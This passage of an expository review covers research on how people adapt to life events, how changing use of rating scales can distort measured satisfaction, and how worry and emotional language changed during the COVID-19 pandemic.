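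People's rankings in life satisfaction are also less stable than they would be if everyone had a fixed set point. In pooled studies, the correlation between a person's satisfaction now and years later levels off at around 0.30, compared with about 0.60 for personality. Diener and colleagues report that life satisfaction changed significantly for 24% of people between the first and last five years of a 17-year stretch of the German panel. Countries also differ in predictable ways. Around 2000, average life satisfaction was 7.85 out of 10 in Canada and 4.65 in Russia. If people adjusted fully to their conditions, such gaps between stable countries should not last.

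Bruce Headey, an Australian researcher who defended the set point, had proposed that personality determines both how happy people usually are and what tends to happen to them. Outgoing people have more good events than withdrawn people, so another party or promotion makes no difference to them, and happiness changes only when events depart from a person's usual pattern. He later revised this theory to explain the lasting changes in the German panel, eventually conceding most of the original claim. He first allowed that some people have an "upside risk" or a "downside risk" of unusual runs of events, and later that happiness also depends on choices such as whom to marry and how to divide time between work and leisure.

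Robert Cummins has defended more of set-point theory. He argues that the body keeps a background mood within a narrow range, much as it regulates temperature. In his model, small troubles push mood to the edge of the range and only a severe one pushes it out, after which it eventually returns. This fits the finding that events affect people's judgements of their lives more than their feelings, because the evidence against a set point mostly concerns judgements. Luhmann and Intelisano think that he and Headey may be describing different things. Cummins's theory is hard to refute because he doesn't specify how long the return takes. A proper test would require recording people's moods for years before and after a disability or a long spell of unemployment, and few researchers have done so.

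After many events, average satisfaction does return to its earlier level, as supporters of the set point can also point out, but this need not mean that the events have stopped mattering. Yap, Anusic and Lucas showed this in a 2012 study, described by Luhmann and Intelisano, which matched people who married with similar people who didn't. Satisfaction tends to decline in early adulthood anyway. Suppose two friends both rate their lives 7.5 at 27. One marries, rises to 7.8, and is back at 7.5 by 33. The other stays single and slips to 7.2. The married friend has returned to his old level, but he is probably 0.3 points better off than if he had stayed single. When Yap and colleagues made this comparison with real data, the benefit of marriage lasted. Easterlin had argued in *Building a Better Theory of Well-Being* (2003) that marriage, divorce and disability all have lasting effects, and that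 only gains in income wear off. Evidence from Swedish lottery winners suggests that he was too pessimistic about money.

### What yearly surveys miss

With yearly interviews, the same group can include a widow interviewed a week after the funeral and another interviewed eleven months after it. If a death lowers satisfaction by 3 points at once, and half of the remaining loss disappears every three months, the average loss over the first year is about 1 point. A steady loss of 1 point would give the same average, although a person with the shrinking loss would have nearly recovered by the end of the year and a person with the steady loss would not have started to recover.

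Most panel surveys also record the month in which an event happened, so researchers can track adaptation in finer detail than year by year. *Zooming in on Life Events* (2012) reports that dating events to within three months instead of twelve gave a clearer view of adaptation, especially after negative events. In 2023, Ansgar Hudde and Marita Jacob proposed that researchers estimate a separate effect for every month.

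Monthly figures are based on fewer people and fluctuate more, so Hudde and Jacob smoothed them. Josef Brüderl disagreed with their procedure, and the three then wrote *What You Need to Know When Estimating Monthly Impact Functions* together (Brüderl, Hudde and Jacob, 2025). They agreed that the smoothing had probably made the margins of error too narrow, which can make noise look like a real but brief dip. They recommended bootstrapping, which means re-estimating the curve on many random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. Monthly estimates should eventually replace the rough times in the table, but those that used the earlier smoothing need wider margins first.

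In 1996 Eunkook Suh, Ed Diener and Frank Fujita found that only events from the past three months predicted people's current well-being, and concluded that the effects of most events fade in less than three months. Luhmann and Intelisano object that the study did not trace how each person's well-being changed over time. It only counted the events each person reported, so a death could count the same as a parking fine. *Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being?* compared people who had been through stressful events with matched controls, and found that life satisfaction, self-esteem and three other measures stayed fairly stable over a year. That is good evidence of resilience on average, but yearly surveys would miss a drop that began and ended between them.

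### What speeds or slows adjustment?

How well people adjust probably depends most on whether the trouble continues. Clark and colleagues studied layoffs and unemployment in the same people, using the same methods. They found that the shock of losing a particular job faded within two years, once they had accounted for current unemployment, but being out of work stayed bad for men as long as it lasted. Whether the trouble continues can't be the whole explanation, though, because a widow's loss continues too, and most widows recover most of the way.

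Frederick and Loewenstein propose a formula for the exceptions, in which the feeling a condition produces has two parts. One is a response to how far the condition is from what the person is used to, and the other is a constant for how good or bad the condition is in itself. When people are fully used to being unemployed, the first part is zero and only the constant remains. This describes the German results well, but researchers can only learn the size of the constant by seeing whether people recover, so the formula doesn't predict which conditions people will get used to.

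A strong first reaction seems to predict a lasting one. Lucas and colleagues found that newly married people's reactions around the wedding accounted for nearly 80% of the differences in their long-run change. But they had no comparison group for this, and getting a better job in the same year as the wedding would raise both the initial reaction and the long-run change.

People's surroundings also seem to affect how quickly they adjust. Unemployment hurt Germans more in years when jobs were scarce, which suggests that people recover faster when they can see a way out. The evidence on unemployment fits this explanation better than the idea that a misfortune is easier to bear when many others share it. However, the pattern comes only from Germany, where other things changed over the same decades.

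People's outlook and habits may also affect how quickly they adjust, though the evidence comes mostly from small or short studies. Greyling and Rossouw cite research on Greek students during the 2015 bailout referendum, in which those with more hopeful expectations lost less well-being and recovered sooner. For good changes, Sonja Lyubomirsky and colleagues predict that variety and appreciation slow adjustment. By their account, someone should enjoy a pay rise for longer if they spend it on different things, and keep noticing them, than if they spend it at the same restaurant every week. One short longitudinal study gave the prediction initial support.

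## Do people adapt, or do they change how they answer?

Ingrid, a hypothetical cellist, rates her life 7 out of 10. Then an accident weakens her left hand, and she can no longer play professionally. A year later she answers 5.5, and by the fourth year she is back at 7. A panel study would count her as fully recovered, and she may well be. But she may also have stopped thinking of concert tours when she imagines a 10, in which case she is giving the same number to a worse life.

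| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How satisfied she is, on her old scale | 7.0 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| The life she now calls a 10, on her old scale | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| Her answer | 7.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

In this version her answers have recovered completely, though two-thirds of her loss remains. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, write such rescaling as a formula:

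rating = (feeling − k) / d

Here k is the feeling that a person rates 0, and d is the size of each step on the scale compared with its old size. If the steps grow by 10%, a person who used to rate their life 8 rates the same life 7.3. If the whole scale moves up by 2 instead, they rate it 6. Ingrid's steps have shrunk to 0.86 of their old size. After a lasting improvement the steps may grow, which makes the gain seem to wear off even though the person still feels it.

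On the hedonic treadmill, by contrast, people's feelings change because rising aspirations make them harder to please, whereas people who rescale are as pleased as ever but grade more strictly. Both accounts predict the same ratings, and Prati and Senik say that no study has definitively distinguished between them. Stevens raised a similar objection to Helson's experiments, arguing that people had changed how they used the word "heavy".

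Most analyses of life satisfaction assume that each person uses the scale in the same way over time. *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) examined this assumption through long interviews. Many people don't think the assumption holds for them. When Prati and Senik asked 1,627 Americans about their idea of the best possible life, 42% said it was higher than five years earlier and 20% said it was lower. About 30% thought that neither end of their scale had moved.

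### Ways to check the scale

One way to check whether people have changed how they answer is to have them rate the same short description of a stranger's life at different times. If Ingrid gave the stranger a 6 before her accident and a 7 four years later, her scale has probably moved. This assumes that she rates strangers and herself on the same scale, and that she still reads the description the same way. She might not, since an injured cellist might see more good in a quiet life than a touring one would. *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* (Harrison, 2025) reports that studies using such descriptions, called vignettes, typically find modest changes in how people use the scale, but few long-running surveys include them.

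Calibration questions ask people to rate something researchers can measure, such as the brightness of a light. Researchers who use them assume that someone who is reluctant to give lights high ratings is also reluctant to give their life one. The questions may help when comparing two people, but they would probably miss what happened to Ingrid, because her idea of a good life has changed while she still judges brightness as she did before.

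In the then-test, researchers ask people to rate their past again on today's scale. Ingrid's old 7 becomes 8.1 on her smaller steps, so in the fourth year she would say that her life used to be about an 8 and is now a 7. The comparison shows the loss that her yearly answers missed, if she remembers correctly. Blome and Augustin (2016) explain in *Measuring change in subjective wellbeing* that medical researchers face a dilemma, because a changed scale can distort ratings taken before and after a treatment, and faulty recall can distort ratings of the past.

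Researchers can also compare people's daily mood with their overall judgement of life, because in theory only the judgement depends on an idea of the best possible life. Harrison reports that Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger found in 2006 that life circumstances affected both about equally, and saw "scant evidence" of rescaling. But this comparison assumes that mood and judgement would respond alike without rescaling, and in the pooled studies of life events, most events affected judgements more.

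It is simpler to ask people whether they are more or less satisfied than a year ago. Ingrid can answer "less" without choosing a number. *Why you should measure subjective changes* (Kaiser and Prati, 2025) reports that 37% of British people who gave the same rating two years running said they felt better or worse. Life events explained 4 to 12 times as much of the variation in answers to the direct question as in the differences between yearly ratings.

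That is a large advantage, but part of it may come from reasoning instead of feeling. Easterlin thought that when people are asked about their past satisfaction, they recall their circumstances and judge them by present standards. Someone who has just been promoted could conclude that life must be better without remembering how last year felt. Their answer would then track events closely because they inferred it from those events.

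### Bad memory or a moved scale?

The then-test is only as reliable as people's memories, and Prati and Senik (2020) found in *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* that memory of happiness is biased. In the British panel, 25% of answers were "more satisfied" than a year ago and 16% were "less satisfied", although ratings had fallen slightly more often than they had risen. Happy people tended to exaggerate how much their lives had improved, and unhappy people tended to exaggerate how much theirs had worsened. The published version, *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, found the same asymmetry in four surveys of more than 60,000 adults.

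They called these differences memory errors because they assumed that people's scales stayed stable, and they had some evidence for this. In 2016 the German panel showed people nine drawings of how satisfaction might have changed over ten years and asked which one matched their own. The average yearly ratings of the people who chose each drawing followed its shape quite closely. But the drawings have no numbers on them, so the shapes would have matched nearly as well if everyone's scale had stretched by a tenth.

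In the 2026 paper, Prati and Senik instead treat most of the difference between remembered and recorded satisfaction as rescaling. To estimate how much comes from memory, they asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives, then asked them two weeks later to rate their lives as of two weeks before. The recalled ratings averaged 0.12 points lower. People's use of the scale should hardly change in two weeks, so Prati and Senik attribute the 0.12 points to memory and deduct the same amount whether people are recalling two weeks or five years.

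To test whether the bias stays constant, they had 557 British people recall their income brackets from one and two years earlier. The average error was the same for both. But income is a poor stand-in for happiness, because people can use their job title and bank statements to recall it. Prati and Senik's own 2020 paper cites experiments in which people judged their distant past selves more harshly than their present selves, even when ratings made at the time showed no improvement. If people judge their past more harshly the further back it is, memory bias accounts for more than 0.12 points of a five-year difference.

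### Has the German scale stretched?

Harrison, at Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, looked for rescaling without relying on memory, using about 650,000 observations from the German panel between 1991 and 2022. Suppose losing a job has always hurt by the same amount. If each step on the scale now covers more happiness than it used to, losing a job will lower people's answers by fewer steps, just as a table measures shorter on a stretched ruler.

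From 13 candidate events, Harrison kept five that the survey had recorded from the start and that clearly moved satisfaction in the same direction in every full five-year period. For each event, Harrison compared how ratings changed over the year in which it happened, for people who experienced it and for people who could have but didn't. The preferred version also adjusted for age and for how common the event was in each person's region and age group. Harrison then scaled each event's effect to 1 in the first period, tracked it through later periods, and averaged the five, giving more weight to more precise estimates.

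| Event | How its effect changed | Share of the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving in with a partner | Weakened clearly | 35% |
| Starting a relationship | Some signs of weakening | 23% |
| Becoming unemployed | Weakened, from about −0.6 to −0.3 points | 20% |
| Death of a partner | No clear change | 12% |
| Separation | No clear change | About 10% |

The average effect fell by about 35%. If the true effects stayed the same, each step on the rating scale must now cover about 1.54 times (1/0.65) as much happiness as before. Germans' recent average of about 7.4 would then be about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s, so their happiness could be up to about 50% higher than their ratings suggest.

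Harrison calls this a plausible upper bound. The estimate also assumes that the steps on the scale are evenly spaced and that the life people rate 0 is as good as it was before. The even spacing is fairly safe, since people tend to space their answers evenly when they rate something measurable, such as height, on a similar scale. But the method can't check whether the zero has moved. If it had dropped by about 4 points, Germans would be as happy as before.

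### Do the events themselves matter less now?

Another explanation is that the events now hurt or please people less. Harrison thinks this less likely, because there is no obvious reason why such different events should all affect people less, and because the decline also appears when only the first occurrence of each event is counted. The decline began before the pandemic, and it remained after allowing for people's income, so savings don't seem to be softening the effect of bad events.

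The income result is awkward for Harrison too. The usual explanation of rescaling is that rising living standards raise people's idea of a 10. In that case, controlling for income should have removed at least some of the decline. If the scale did stretch, the cause is unknown.

The differences between events are a bigger problem. If people had stretched the scale, all five effects would have shrunk in the same proportion, but only three weakened, and those three make up nearly 80% of the average. Harrison replies, correctly, that the other two estimates are imprecise. The estimate for a partner's death is 1.17 times its starting value, with a margin of error from about 0.63 to 1.72, so a 35% fall is only just within the range.

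Those three effects might also have weakened for ordinary reasons. Moving in together may be less of a milestone than it was in 1991, and losing a job may hurt less now that Germans can find new work more easily. Harrison tested whether unemployment hurts less where it is common and found no sign of it. But high unemployment could reduce the stigma while making new jobs harder to find, and the two could cancel out. Bereavement is the event whose meaning is least likely to have changed in thirty years, and its effect has not visibly shrunk. So the German data are probably better evidence that some events have changed than that the whole scale stretched by half.

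### A much happier America?

Prati and Senik get an even larger figure from American polls. In 1959 the average rating was 6.58. In 1964 a new sample rated their lives five years earlier at 5.92, or 6.04 after the correction for memory. Dividing 6.58 by 6.04 gives 1.09, so each step on the scale had grown by 9%, and the 1964 average of 6.81 was equivalent to 7.4 on the 1959 scale.

After repeating this up to 2008, Prati and Senik estimate that the average American stood at 17.2 on a scale that originally ended at 10, about two and a half times the 1959 level. If they instead assume that the whole scale moved up without stretching, satisfaction roughly doubled. Any error in the memory correction accumulates with each step. Satisfaction still rose when they made the correction five times as large, though by less. They don't take either figure literally, because both assume that people never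 adapt. They expect the truth to lie between these figures and the nearly flat ratings.

Their method can also lower estimates of satisfaction. Ukrainians' average rating was the same in 2023, after Russia's invasion, as in 2018, but those interviewed in 2023 remembered 2018 as much better. After correction, satisfaction had dropped by almost two points. In France, 2020 was one of the happiest years on record in the raw ratings, but the corrected ratings fell that year. It would be strange if war had left Ukrainians as satisfied as before, so rescaling is a believable explanation. But unhappy people tend to remember the past as better than they rated it at the time, and a constant correction of 0.12 doesn't allow for that, so the corrected drop may be too large.

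### How rescaling changes the measured speeds

These estimates imply similar rates of stretching. The American one works out at about 2% a year and Harrison's at about 1.5%, and Prati and Senik put the French rate at 1.9% for 2016 to 2023. All three count everything otherwise unexplained as stretching of the scale, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Stretching at that rate would hardly affect the recovery times for life events. After five years at 2% a year, a loss of 1 point would show up as 0.9. Stretching matters much more for changes that take decades, because people's lives could slowly improve or decline while average ratings stayed almost flat.

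The event itself can change how someone like Ingrid uses the scale. Kaiser's *Using Memories to Assess the Intrapersonal Comparability of Wellbeing Reports* estimated the size of this change from British people's answers about whether they were more or less satisfied than a year before. Events usually moved people's satisfaction and their use of the scale in the same direction, and unemployment and widowhood moved the scale most. A widow's standards drop along with her satisfaction, so her ratings understate the loss. These shifts were generally too small to change the sign or statistical significance of an effect. That is reassuring about whether an event hurts, but less so about how long it hurts, because ratings can stay below their old level for years and still return to it before the person has recovered.

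Widows may therefore take longer to recover than the two to eight years the panels suggest. The finding that unemployed men don't recover is more reliable, because lower standards would have made them appear to recover, and they didn't. The finding that gains fade is more doubtful. When Prati and Senik applied their correction to West German data from the 1980s, the estimated first-year effect of a birth rose from −0.15 points to +0.20 if the scale had stretched, or to about zero if it had shifted.

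The same correction gives results that vary too much to produce a revised table of recovery times. The estimated effect of losing a spouse was −0.60 in the raw ratings, −0.80 if the scale had shifted, and −0.04 if it had stretched. The data included only 70 bereavements, but the stretching assumption is hard to accept because it implies that a spouse's death does almost no harm.

Counts of comments about the weather avoid the problem of shifting rating scales, because people who post aren't choosing a number between 0 and 10. But the counts measure surprise, not how people feel. Moore and colleagues' mood scores, which showed no recovery, don't depend on a rating scale either. Ratings can recover because people's standards have dropped, and comments can fade because people have come to expect the new conditions, so both are more likely to make adjustment to a bad condition look too fast than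 too slow.

Prati and Senik recommend that yearly surveys also ask people how satisfied they were a year ago, and at least once how satisfied they were two weeks ago, to measure memory error. Almost no large panel has done this. The German panel asked about the previous year in the mid-1980s and then dropped the question.

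## How did worry change during the COVID-19 pandemic?

Unlike the loss of a job or a spouse, the COVID-19 pandemic endangered whole countries at once, and health authorities published daily counts of infections and deaths. Researchers can therefore compare how dangerous people thought the virus was with how much it was spreading around them. The virus also came in waves, so an infection rate that had once alarmed people often returned months later. A calmer reaction the second time would suggest that they had adjusted.

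A fall in worry during the pandemic would not show why people worried less. Suppose a town records 100 infections a day in April and again in October, and a shopkeeper there worries half as much the second time. Perhaps she has habituated to the daily count. But she may also have good reasons to worry less. Doctors may have better treatments, she may have been vaccinated, or she may have learned that fewer patients die than she believed in April. Changing a belief to fit better information is called updating, and it would be sensible even if she had not habituated at all.

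Under psychophysical numbing, people's response grows less than in proportion to the harm, so ten times as many infections might only double her worry. This can't explain her calm in October, because numbing depends on the size of a harm and not on how long people have lived with it. The table uses invented figures to show how worried she would be, on an arbitrary scale, if only one process were at work.

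| Process | 10 infections a day, April | 100 a day, April | 100 a day, October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habituation | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Updating | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Psychophysical numbing | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Researchers can't tell from infection counts and worry scores alone whether people are getting used to the disease or updating their beliefs about it, because the numbers are the same in both cases. They also need to know what people believe about it.

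### The same infection rate, months later

Zozmann, Schüler and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous and policy-induced behavior change during the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared perceived risk at the same infection rate in Germany. They took the average perceived risk in each of the 16 states at 21 points between August 2020 and April 2022, and fitted this model:

perceived risk = a + b × ln(infections per 100,000 people in the past week) + c × days since the first survey + state effect

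The estimate of b was positive, so people felt more at risk when infections rose. The estimate of c was negative, so the same infection rate worried them less as time passed.

Zozmann and colleagues call this result tentative because it rests on 336 state averages, and they can't say what caused the decline. Germany's vaccination campaign began partway through the study period, and the model assumes that perceived risk fell in a straight line, so it can't distinguish a slow decline that began in 2020 from a drop once people had been vaccinated.

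Germans' behaviour before the vaccines is some evidence that the virus had already begun to worry them less. In March 2020 they cut their travel drastically, and much of the cut came before the first national lockdown. They cut it less in the autumn, even though the virus was more widespread. Online news coverage of the virus and Google searches about it also stayed fairly low through November, except around events such as the announcement of a lockdown. Zozmann and colleagues think the government's message mattered too, since politicians had agreed on strict measures in the spring but argued about them in the autumn.

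People were still reacting to infections, though. Weekly infections rose from 13 to 193 per 100,000 between 1 October and 24 December. In the model, that rise is associated with a fall of a little over 20% in mobility, and stricter rules with a fall of about 9%.

Evidence from Hong Kong more strongly suggests that people were updating their beliefs. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Psychobehavioral Responses and Likelihood of Receiving COVID-19 Vaccines during the Pandemic*, surveyed residents online in five rounds between January and September 2020. The share who considered the disease serious fell from 97.4% to 77.2%, while the share who thought they would have a good chance of surviving an infection rose from 18.6% to 67.2%. The share who thought a cure likely rose from 16.6% to 57.2%.

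At first, people had thought COVID-19 was far more serious than it was. By April 2021 Hong Kong had recorded 205 deaths among 11,550 confirmed cases, or under 2%. So perceived seriousness fell at least partly because people were correcting a mistake. Vaccines played no part, because the surveys ended before any vaccine trial had reported results.

Americans also overestimated the risk at first, on average. In *Know your epidemic, know your response*, a survey from 10 to 16 March 2020, they put their chance of dying if infected at an average of 14%, more than ten times the common estimates. Almost a quarter thought the chance was zero and another 40% put it at 10% or less, so a minority with very high estimates pulled up the average. Someone who started at 50% and later saw the real figures would have become much calmer without getting used to the danger.

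In the Hong Kong surveys, the share of respondents who often thought about COVID-19 fell from 76.2% to 48.6%, but the share who worried about it stayed between 85.7% and 96.8%. This resembles the American temperature study, in which people commented less over time but their mood did not recover.

The measured level of worry may be slightly too high, because the people who kept answering may have been more concerned than those who stopped. The first round had 1,715 participants, and each later round had between 441 and 644. About four-fifths of the sample were under 45.

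### Worry that lasted or returned

In the United Kingdom, people's sense of risk from COVID-19 fell and then rose again, whereas it should have kept falling if they had simply been getting used to the virus. *COVID-19 risk perception* (2021) describes five surveys in which a total of 6,281 people rated the risk on a scale from 1 to 7. The average fell from 5.45 in March 2020 to 4.90 in July, then rose to 5.35 by January 2021, which was not significantly different from the starting level. The paper calls this a longitudinal analysis, but it is a repeated cross-section and can't show how any one person's worry changed.

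The return to 5.35 is hard to interpret because the danger had changed. In January 2021 the country was in its third national lockdown and recording tens of thousands of cases a day, far more than in March 2020. People may have needed a much bigger epidemic to feel as worried. But in March 2020 few people could get a test and nobody knew how the epidemic would unfold, so the official count was a poor guide to how frightening the situation was.

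Overall, the count correlated only weakly with people's ratings of risk (0.10) and accounted for about 1% of the differences between them. The survey date accounted for 3.5%, and the degree of individualism in a person's outlook accounted for about 11%. A national average can therefore stay steady or move a little while people within the country disagree a great deal.

Taiwan's first large COVID-19 outbreak came after most people had been vaccinated. For *Why Do We Not Wear Masks Anymore during the COVID-19 Wave?* (2024), Yang, Lin and colleagues surveyed 462 people in early 2022, when strict controls had kept cases to around 60 a day. They surveyed another 505 in May, when the Omicron variant pushed cases to 60,000 a day. People in the second survey were much more worried, but they thought the disease less severe and were less willing to wear masks or take similar precautions.

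Yang and colleagues argue that this rules out habituation, since people who had got used to the virus would have worried less. Two years of pandemic news had not made the people studied indifferent to a sudden outbreak at home. But they had little local experience of infection to get used to, so the result is weaker evidence about people who had lived through several waves.

The researchers attribute the drop in precautions to the Peltzman effect, in which a safety measure makes people feel safe enough to take more risks. During the outbreak, people with more favourable attitudes to vaccines worried less, and people who worried less were less willing to take precautions. But this can't be the full explanation, because attitudes to vaccines hardly changed between the surveys and average worry rose, which by this reasoning should have made people more willing to take precautions. Taiwan had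 also switched from trying to eliminate the virus to living with it, which may have persuaded people that precautions mattered less. The participants were mostly in their twenties and recruited through social media, so older people may have reacted differently.

Two Italian studies also measured feelings separately from judgements of risk. *Through the Second Wave* (Guazzini, Pesce and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,556 people in April 2020 with 501 others in October and November. The second group thought infection more likely (8.06 against 6.68 on a scale from 2 to 10) but had slightly fewer negative feelings in general. Feelings about the virus itself did not differ significantly between the groups. *Are you afraid of COVID-19?* (Phillips, 2025) cites another Italian study in which people's feelings about the risk stayed high while their reasoned estimates of it fell. Together with the results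 from Hong Kong and Taiwan, these findings suggest that worry was more durable than the belief that the disease was severe.

Following the same people over time is a better test of whether worry responds to the local epidemic. Guevara Beltran, Ayers and colleagues (2024) questioned 1,006 people up to 14 times between March and August 2020 for *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic*. About half lived in continental Europe, 28% in the UK or Ireland and 17% in North America. On average, the perceived likelihood of infection fell from March to May, then rose until August.

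They report that perceived risk was higher when local prevalence was higher, but the simple correlation within each person over time was −0.01. A positive link appeared only in a model that also allowed for the passage of time, and it was strongest at the start. They could match only 520 people to local data, and they used the total number of cases so far, which can only rise and is therefore a poor measure of how much virus is circulating in a given week. The finding that perceived risk dipped and then recovered is more solid, and it shows that a fall over two months need not be permanent.

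### Distress before, during and after

The Understanding America Study, a panel run by the University of Southern California, measured general distress, not only worry about the virus. It did so before the pandemic, in 34 waves of COVID-19 surveys, and again in early 2024. Its questionnaire asks how often people have felt anxious, worried or depressed in the past two weeks, and scores the answers from 0 to 12. Angrisani, Atella and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 4,030 people in *How personality traits shape susceptibility to mental distress in times of crisis*.

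Distress jumped in March 2020 and then declined, but by 2024 it had not returned to its earlier level. Angrisani and colleagues note that distress had been rising in the United States before the pandemic, so some of the remaining gap may be unrelated to the virus. They had no comparison group of Americans who missed the pandemic, so the panel can't show how much of the initial jump would eventually have faded.

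The quarter of people who scored highest for neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious and upset, had an initial rise about 1.1 points larger than the quarter who scored lowest. The difference narrowed later but was still significant at the end.

People in other panels recovered faster on average. Angrisani and colleagues cite a review of 65 studies that followed people over time, in which mental health symptoms peaked in March and April 2020 and had fallen back towards earlier levels by mid-year. Anxiety improved more than depression. A second review, of 134 groups of people, found no large lasting rise in distress across the population, though women and people with earlier mental health problems did worse. Most people seem to have recovered much of their usual mood within a few months, even though the danger continued.

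### How concern grows with the number of deaths

Psychophysical numbing takes its name from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities. In the nineteenth century Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner developed the idea that people notice ratios. If someone can just tell 100 g from 105 g, they will need about 210 g to notice a difference from 200 g. Each noticeable step multiplies the weight by the same amount, so the sensation grows with the logarithm of the weight:

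p = k × log(s / s₀)

Here p is the perceived size, s the actual size, s₀ the smallest amount a person can perceive, and k how sensitive they are. S. S. Stevens, the critic of Helson's weight experiments, preferred a power law:

p = ν × s^β

The constant ν sets the size of the response to one unit. If the exponent β is below 1, each additional unit adds less to the response. Psychologists later applied both laws to deaths. In one set of experiments on how people judge deaths in war, the best-fitting exponent was 0.32, which implies that ten times as many deaths seem only about twice as bad.

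In *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic*, Dyer and Kolic (2020) tested both laws outside the laboratory, using about 20 million tweets about the virus collected from 12 countries between March and June 2020. For each country and day, they compared the number of deaths with how far the share of words about death in these tweets exceeded the usual share on Twitter.

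The table uses their estimates for the United Kingdom and sets the response to 100 deaths a day at 1.

| Deaths a day | If response were proportional | Weber–Fechner law | Power law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 500 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

In the power-law version, exponents ranged from 0.085 in Chile to 0.36 in Australia, excluding Spain, where daily deaths did not predict the words. The highest exponents are close to the laboratory figure, but the lowest implies that a tenfold rise in deaths produces only about a fifth more talk of death.

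Neither law fitted much better than a straight line. The average error was about 15% of the range of the data for each law, against 16% for a line. The Weber–Fechner law fitted best in seven countries, the power law in two, and the line in three, including Spain. Dyer and Kolic also removed spikes caused by other events, such as the murder of George Floyd in the United States. The evidence for a flattening curve is reasonable for most countries, particularly Canada, Mexico and the United States. However, it is based on how often people used words about death, which measures attention rather than sorrow.

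### Why did emotional words fade?

Dyer and Kolic found that words for anger, anxiety and other emotions were most common in mid-to-late March, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic and many governments imposed lockdowns. Emotional words then became rarer for the rest of the period, even as people wrote more about death and, in English, used more analytical language.

They interpret this fall in emotional words as numbing, but neither law predicts it. Both curves flatten but keep rising, so more deaths should always produce at least a little more emotion. Some psychologists describe a stronger effect, the collapse of compassion, in which people care less as the number of victims grows. That could explain why emotional words became rarer while deaths were rising, but those weeks can't separate the effect of more deaths from the effect of time. By June, daily deaths had fallen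 far in Spain and the United Kingdom and were still climbing in Mexico, yet emotional words had declined in much the same way in most countries. If large numbers had suppressed emotion, it should have revived where the numbers dropped. The passage of time is therefore the better explanation, whether people were habituating, updating or losing interest as the story aged.

Dyer and Kolic also tested for numbing by drawing networks that linked words appearing in the same tweet. If numbing is real, words about death should appear less often alongside emotional words when more people are dying. In nine of the 12 countries, the separation between the two groups of words tracked rising deaths more closely than it did in randomly rewired networks, though in some of the nine the difference was negligible. The word lists were also flawed, since "positive" counted as an emotional word but in 2020 usually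 described a test result. Dyer and Kolic describe this evidence as supportive but not definitive.

Every tweet in the collection contained a term such as "coronavirus", so the data also can't show how many people had stopped talking about the virus. People who tired of the subject and posted about other things dropped out of the data, while news outlets and public bodies, which usually write in a neutral tone, stayed in. If those organisations made up a growing share of the posts, emotional language would become rarer without anyone feeling differently.

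In *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping*, Vargas, Maier and colleagues (2021) counted words from a hand-picked list in about 120 million English tweets posted from March 2020 to June 2021. Negative words became rarer even as American deaths surged at the end of 2020, and kept declining as people were vaccinated.

They attributed the decline during the surge to numbing and the later decline mainly to vaccines. The vaccines surely cheered people up, but the decline had begun months earlier and would probably have continued to some extent without them. Their word list was also crude, since it included "mind" and "feel", which people use in all sorts of moods.

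### Did frightening news lose its effect?

Counts of emotional words can't show what people were reacting to. Stevens, Oh and Taylor (2021), in *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter*, partly addressed this by pairing each tweet with the news article it linked to. By desensitization they mean something close to habituation. They collected 1,465 American tweets from January to December 2020 and measured the percentage of anxious words, such as "risk" and "worried", in each article and in the tweet that shared it. They then sorted the tweets into four bands by how many Americans had died of COVID-19 by the date of each tweet.

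If people had become desensitized, an anxious article should have produced less anxiety in the tweet as the death toll rose. The paper's statistical tables don't support as firm a conclusion as its summary gives, which is that this happened and that articles "seemingly lost their ability to elicit anxiety".

Most tweets contained no anxious words, so Stevens and colleagues ran two models. One estimated whether a tweet contained any, and the other estimated how many it contained if it did. In each model, three interaction terms test whether the link between article and tweet differed in the higher bands of deaths. A ratio below 1 means the link was weaker than in the first band.

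| Total deaths so far | Link with whether a tweet had any anxious words | Link with how many it had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22,253 to 133,665 | 0.71 (p = 0.36) | 0.78 (p = 0.14) |
| 133,666 to 193,321 | 1.32 (p = 0.55) | 0.61 (p = 0.06) |
| 193,322 or more | 1.90 (p = 0.18) | 0.78 (p = 0.28) |

None of the six ratios is significant at the 5% level, and two of them suggest a stronger link when more people had died, the opposite of desensitization. The second model's results fit desensitization better, since all three of its ratios are below 1, but its sample was small because it left out every tweet without an anxious word. The study is too small to detect a moderate amount of desensitization, so it doesn't rule it out.

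There is better evidence that anxious language simply became less common. The odds that a tweet contained any anxious words were about 60% lower in the two highest death-toll bands than in the lowest, and the articles people shared became less anxious too. But a total death toll can only rise, so the four bands are also four successive periods of the year. People in the later periods might have been numbed by the toll, used to the news, or better informed about their own risk.

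### Pandemic fatigue

People can also stop taking precautions without worrying less. Some policymakers feared that the public would tire of restrictions and stop complying while the virus was still spreading, an idea known as behavioural fatigue or pandemic fatigue. The best-known test of this idea is a large 2021 study of adherence across many countries by Anna Petherick and colleagues. Zozmann and colleagues summarise the large-scale evidence as showing that compliance declined for at least some precautions, such as physical distancing.

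Critics dispute whether fatigue is a useful scientific concept, partly because compliance can fall for other reasons. The burden of staying away from friends grows each month, whether or not a person is tired of the rules. People may also stop following instructions that keep changing, or stop trusting the government that issues them. Zozmann and colleagues found that Germans who doubted the government's information were much more likely to call its measures excessive. Between April 2020 and April 2022, the share who thought the measures adequate fell. More people called them excessive, as general weariness would predict, but more people also called them insufficient.

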